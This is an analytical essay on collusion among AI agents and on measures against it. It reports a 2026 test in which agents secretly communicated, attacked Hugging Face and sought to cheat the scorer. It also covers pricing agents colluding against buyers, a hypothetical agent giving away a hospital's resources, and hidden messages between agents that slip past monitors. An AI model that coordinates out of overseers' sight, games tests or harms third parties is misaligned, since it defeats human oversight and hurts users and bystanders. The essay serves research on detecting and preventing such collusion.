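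In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models and intended the agents to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents with different tasks dividing up the work and adopting one another's goals.

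The attack ledger explains only part of this behaviour. Many of the agents had tasks that seemed impossible, so each stood to gain from a shared method of cheating. But METR also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Some of these already believed the scorer would reject their work, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Others may have cared about the group's success. METR had to rely heavily on AI tools, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records. Its account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than the fact that they coordinated.

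OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training other agents to work together. If so, training agents to cooperate when they have permission can also make them more likely to cooperate when they don't. OpenAI doesn't consider communication between agents a problem in itself, since some of its products depend on it.

### Where people stand among many systems

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer among many superintelligent systems than under one. They imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. People would then have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome if one system defeated all the others, but if many survived, about a tenth would be allies. People could also join coalitions with systems that don't share their values, as small states do with larger ones.

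The strength of this argument depends on how many allies people need. If each of twenty systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of being an ally, the chance of at least one ally is 88 per cent, but the chance of at least four is only 13 per cent. If people need a fifth of all systems on their side, adding many more systems makes them less safe, because the share of allies will settle near a tenth. The systems' values may not be independent either. If every developer uses the same training methods, all twenty systems could turn out alike, and people would then have only a 10 per cent chance of having any allies.

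A balance of power among AI systems could help people even if none of the systems is their ally. Suppose AI systems A and B each control 45 per cent of the resources that would decide a conflict, and people control the other 10 per cent. Any two of the three can outweigh the third, so both A and B have a reason to seek people's support. But A and B can also combine against people, and if A's share grows to 55 per cent, it can outweigh B and people combined.

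Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AI systems. Even if such a war were always fatal to people, having twenty systems would be safer than having one as long as the chance of war was below about 89 per cent, assuming people otherwise needed only one of the twenty as an ally. If they needed four allies, the chance of war would have to be below about 25 per cent.

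Peace between the systems could also be bad for people, because the systems might secure it by giving away something that belongs to people. In the original ledger example, B can stop A's attack by giving A processor time that A values at 16. B could give up its own time, or it could offer time that a hospital has booked. If the hospital can't respond, B loses nothing by giving away the hospital's time. The losers of the tournament between Anthropic's coding agents made a small bargain of this kind at their users' expense.

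The hospital is safer if B needs something from it. Suppose the hospital's engineers also maintain B's servers, B would lose 20 if they stopped, and B's own time is worth 16 to it. B then does better to give up its own time. The hospital is also safer if it can enforce its claim. If the pool's operator would detect the theft with probability 0.6 and fine B 30, B would lose 18 on average, which is also more than 16.

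The first protection lasts only until machines can do the engineers' work, and the second only until B can hide the theft or ignore the fine. The hopeful case for having many AI systems relies on the same two conditions. A coalition partner has to contribute something, and an ally of the hospital can protect it only by making A and B worse off if they steal. People therefore have the most bargaining power while AI systems still depend on them, and would do well to use that time to set up institutions that can enforce their claims later.

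### Limiting what agents know about one another

Making it harder for agents to observe each other can prevent collusion. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two sellers less data about its competitor's past prices, the price increase fell from 22 to 7 per cent. A seller can't punish a competitor's discount without seeing it. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs that knew too little about each other also failed to cooperate.

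Delaying the information can be enough to make a high price unstable. Suppose the two sellers can charge any price, and each values tomorrow's profit at 0.9 of today's. If B sees A's prices every day, the high price is stable because 0.9 is above the threshold of 1/2. If B sees them only once a week, A can undercut B for seven days before B responds, so the high price is stable only if 0.9⁷ is at least 1/2. It is about 0.48, so the high price is no longer stable.

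However, buyers also need to see prices, or a seller gains little by lowering them. A market could delay detailed sales data while still showing current prices, but that would not stop the price matching by Anthropic's agents, which needed only the public listings. Agents could also get round the limits by sending hidden messages. Hammond and colleagues suggest paraphrasing agents' messages, which might destroy anything hidden in the wording, but they note that watermarks, a closely related technique, have survived paraphrasing surprisingly well.

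Limits on information also make honest cooperation harder, because A and B need to know something about each other to keep a truce, check a promise or avoid a known cheat. Designers can reduce this problem by restricting only the information that a task doesn't require. Two agents that review each other's work may not need to know which model the other runs, but two that share a power line need to know how much electricity the other will draw. Human overseers can still have full access to information about both agents.

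### Public records and outside enforcement

Agents could record their agreements where regulators and affected people can read them. If two agents agree to charge their lorries at different times to avoid overloading the grid, a public record lets others check that they haven't also divided up their customers.

*Institutional AI* tested a system of published rules, called a governance graph, on language models that set production levels for competing firms. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the main result was that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prompt prohibiting it did not. Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents running GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. The experiments used different games, so an instruction may work in one setting and fail in another. An owner that profits from collusion also has little reason to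 include the instruction.

A record of agreements can't reveal collusion that involves no agreement, such as sellers matching the prices they see on a public board. To catch that, an enforcer has to examine the prices, and it may punish sellers that raised theirs only because their costs rose.

Publication could also harm legitimate partners by exposing trade secrets or the weaknesses that two systems are trying to repair together. It may help the colluders too, because a public record of every sale lets sellers spot a secret discount. Regulators could see the details at once and publish them later, but the parties would have to trust the regulators to keep the details secret until then and to act on them.

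### Different models in one market

If similar agents collude easily, a market with different kinds of agents might be more competitive. Keppo and colleagues found that this depends on what kind of difference there is:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| A patient and a short-sighted language model | 10% |
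| A language model and a simpler learning algorithm | 8% |
| The same pair, with the simpler algorithm no longer learning | 2% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

The simpler algorithm could not interpret the language model's signals to raise prices, so stable collusion never developed. When a larger language model was paired with a smaller one, they colluded almost as much as two equal models, because the larger set a high price and the smaller followed. Adding sellers eventually reduced collusion, although three sellers raised prices more than two did.

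Lee compared inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a market with four sellers. The sellers all used the same model, split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. Lee ran every such combination 20 times for 200 rounds, and the agents could not communicate. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned. They captured 72 per cent when all four used Gemini, 24 per cent with DeepSeek and zero with GPT.

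Mixing vendors did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which set the highest opening prices, were more collusive than expected from the separate results for their models. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger versions might behave differently.

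Lee's results also show that less collusion doesn't always mean lower prices. The GPT sellers earned no collusive profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. When two of the four sellers used GPT, prices never settled. Such instability would be a serious drawback for systems that have to coordinate for good reasons, such as sharing a power line. A regulator could require variety in the systems that competing sellers use and still let partners in a joint project use compatible ones.

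### Rewards for reporting

An operator can also reward agents for reporting each other, much as competition authorities offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess. In the example where A and B check each other's work, suppose a reward raises the payoff for being the only one to report from 3 to 8. If the two meet repeatedly and punish a report with the grim trigger, silence is stable only when δ is at least 3/4, up from 1/3.

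This reward fails if the agents can read each other's programs in advance. B would see that A was going to report and would report too, so A would never collect the reward for being the only one. The operator would have to reward every valid report, even when both agents make one. If each agent gets 3 when both report, that is more than the 2 from silence.

Rewards also encourage agents to invent offences. Suppose the operator mistakenly accepts one false report in ten. A false report is then worth 0.3 on average before any fine, so to deter false reports the operator has to fine agents slightly more than 1/3 for each report it rejects. But if it accepts only 60 per cent of true reports, an agent that reports honestly can expect less than 1.7, which is again less than it would get by staying silent. To make honest reporting the better choice, the operator would have to raise the reward above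 3.6 and increase the fine to match.

These calculations are theoretical, and language models may respond differently, especially if they value a partner's success. Rewards could also damage legitimate cooperation, because agents have a reason to share less if they expect their partners to profit from accusing them. An operator can limit this by rewarding only reports it can verify, but then some reports of real collusion will earn no reward, and agents probably won't make them.

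### Liability for owners

Owners choose which agents to deploy and receive the profits, so the law could make them pay for the harm. In the first pricing example, each seller gains 80 a day from the high price, and its half of the buyers' loss is 140. If owners had to compensate buyers in full whenever a court caught them, collusion would still be profitable unless the chance of being caught was above 57 per cent. At a 25 per cent chance, the penalty for each seller would have to exceed 320 a day, more than twice its share of the harm.

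Deciding which owner should pay is harder. Competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee points out, and agents that only watch each other's prices may never make one. Punishing whichever seller raises the price first would often miss the one that profits most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini set the high price but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took more customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five.

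A court could instead hold every seller liable for the share of the excess profit it received. That would cover the followers, but it could also penalise a firm that independently chose a sensible price in a market where others had raised theirs. Owners that can't predict how their agents will behave might respond by banning all contact with competitors' agents, which would also end useful cooperation such as warnings about security flaws. The law could reduce this risk by exempting specified kinds of exchange if owners keep records showing that their agents discussed nothing else.
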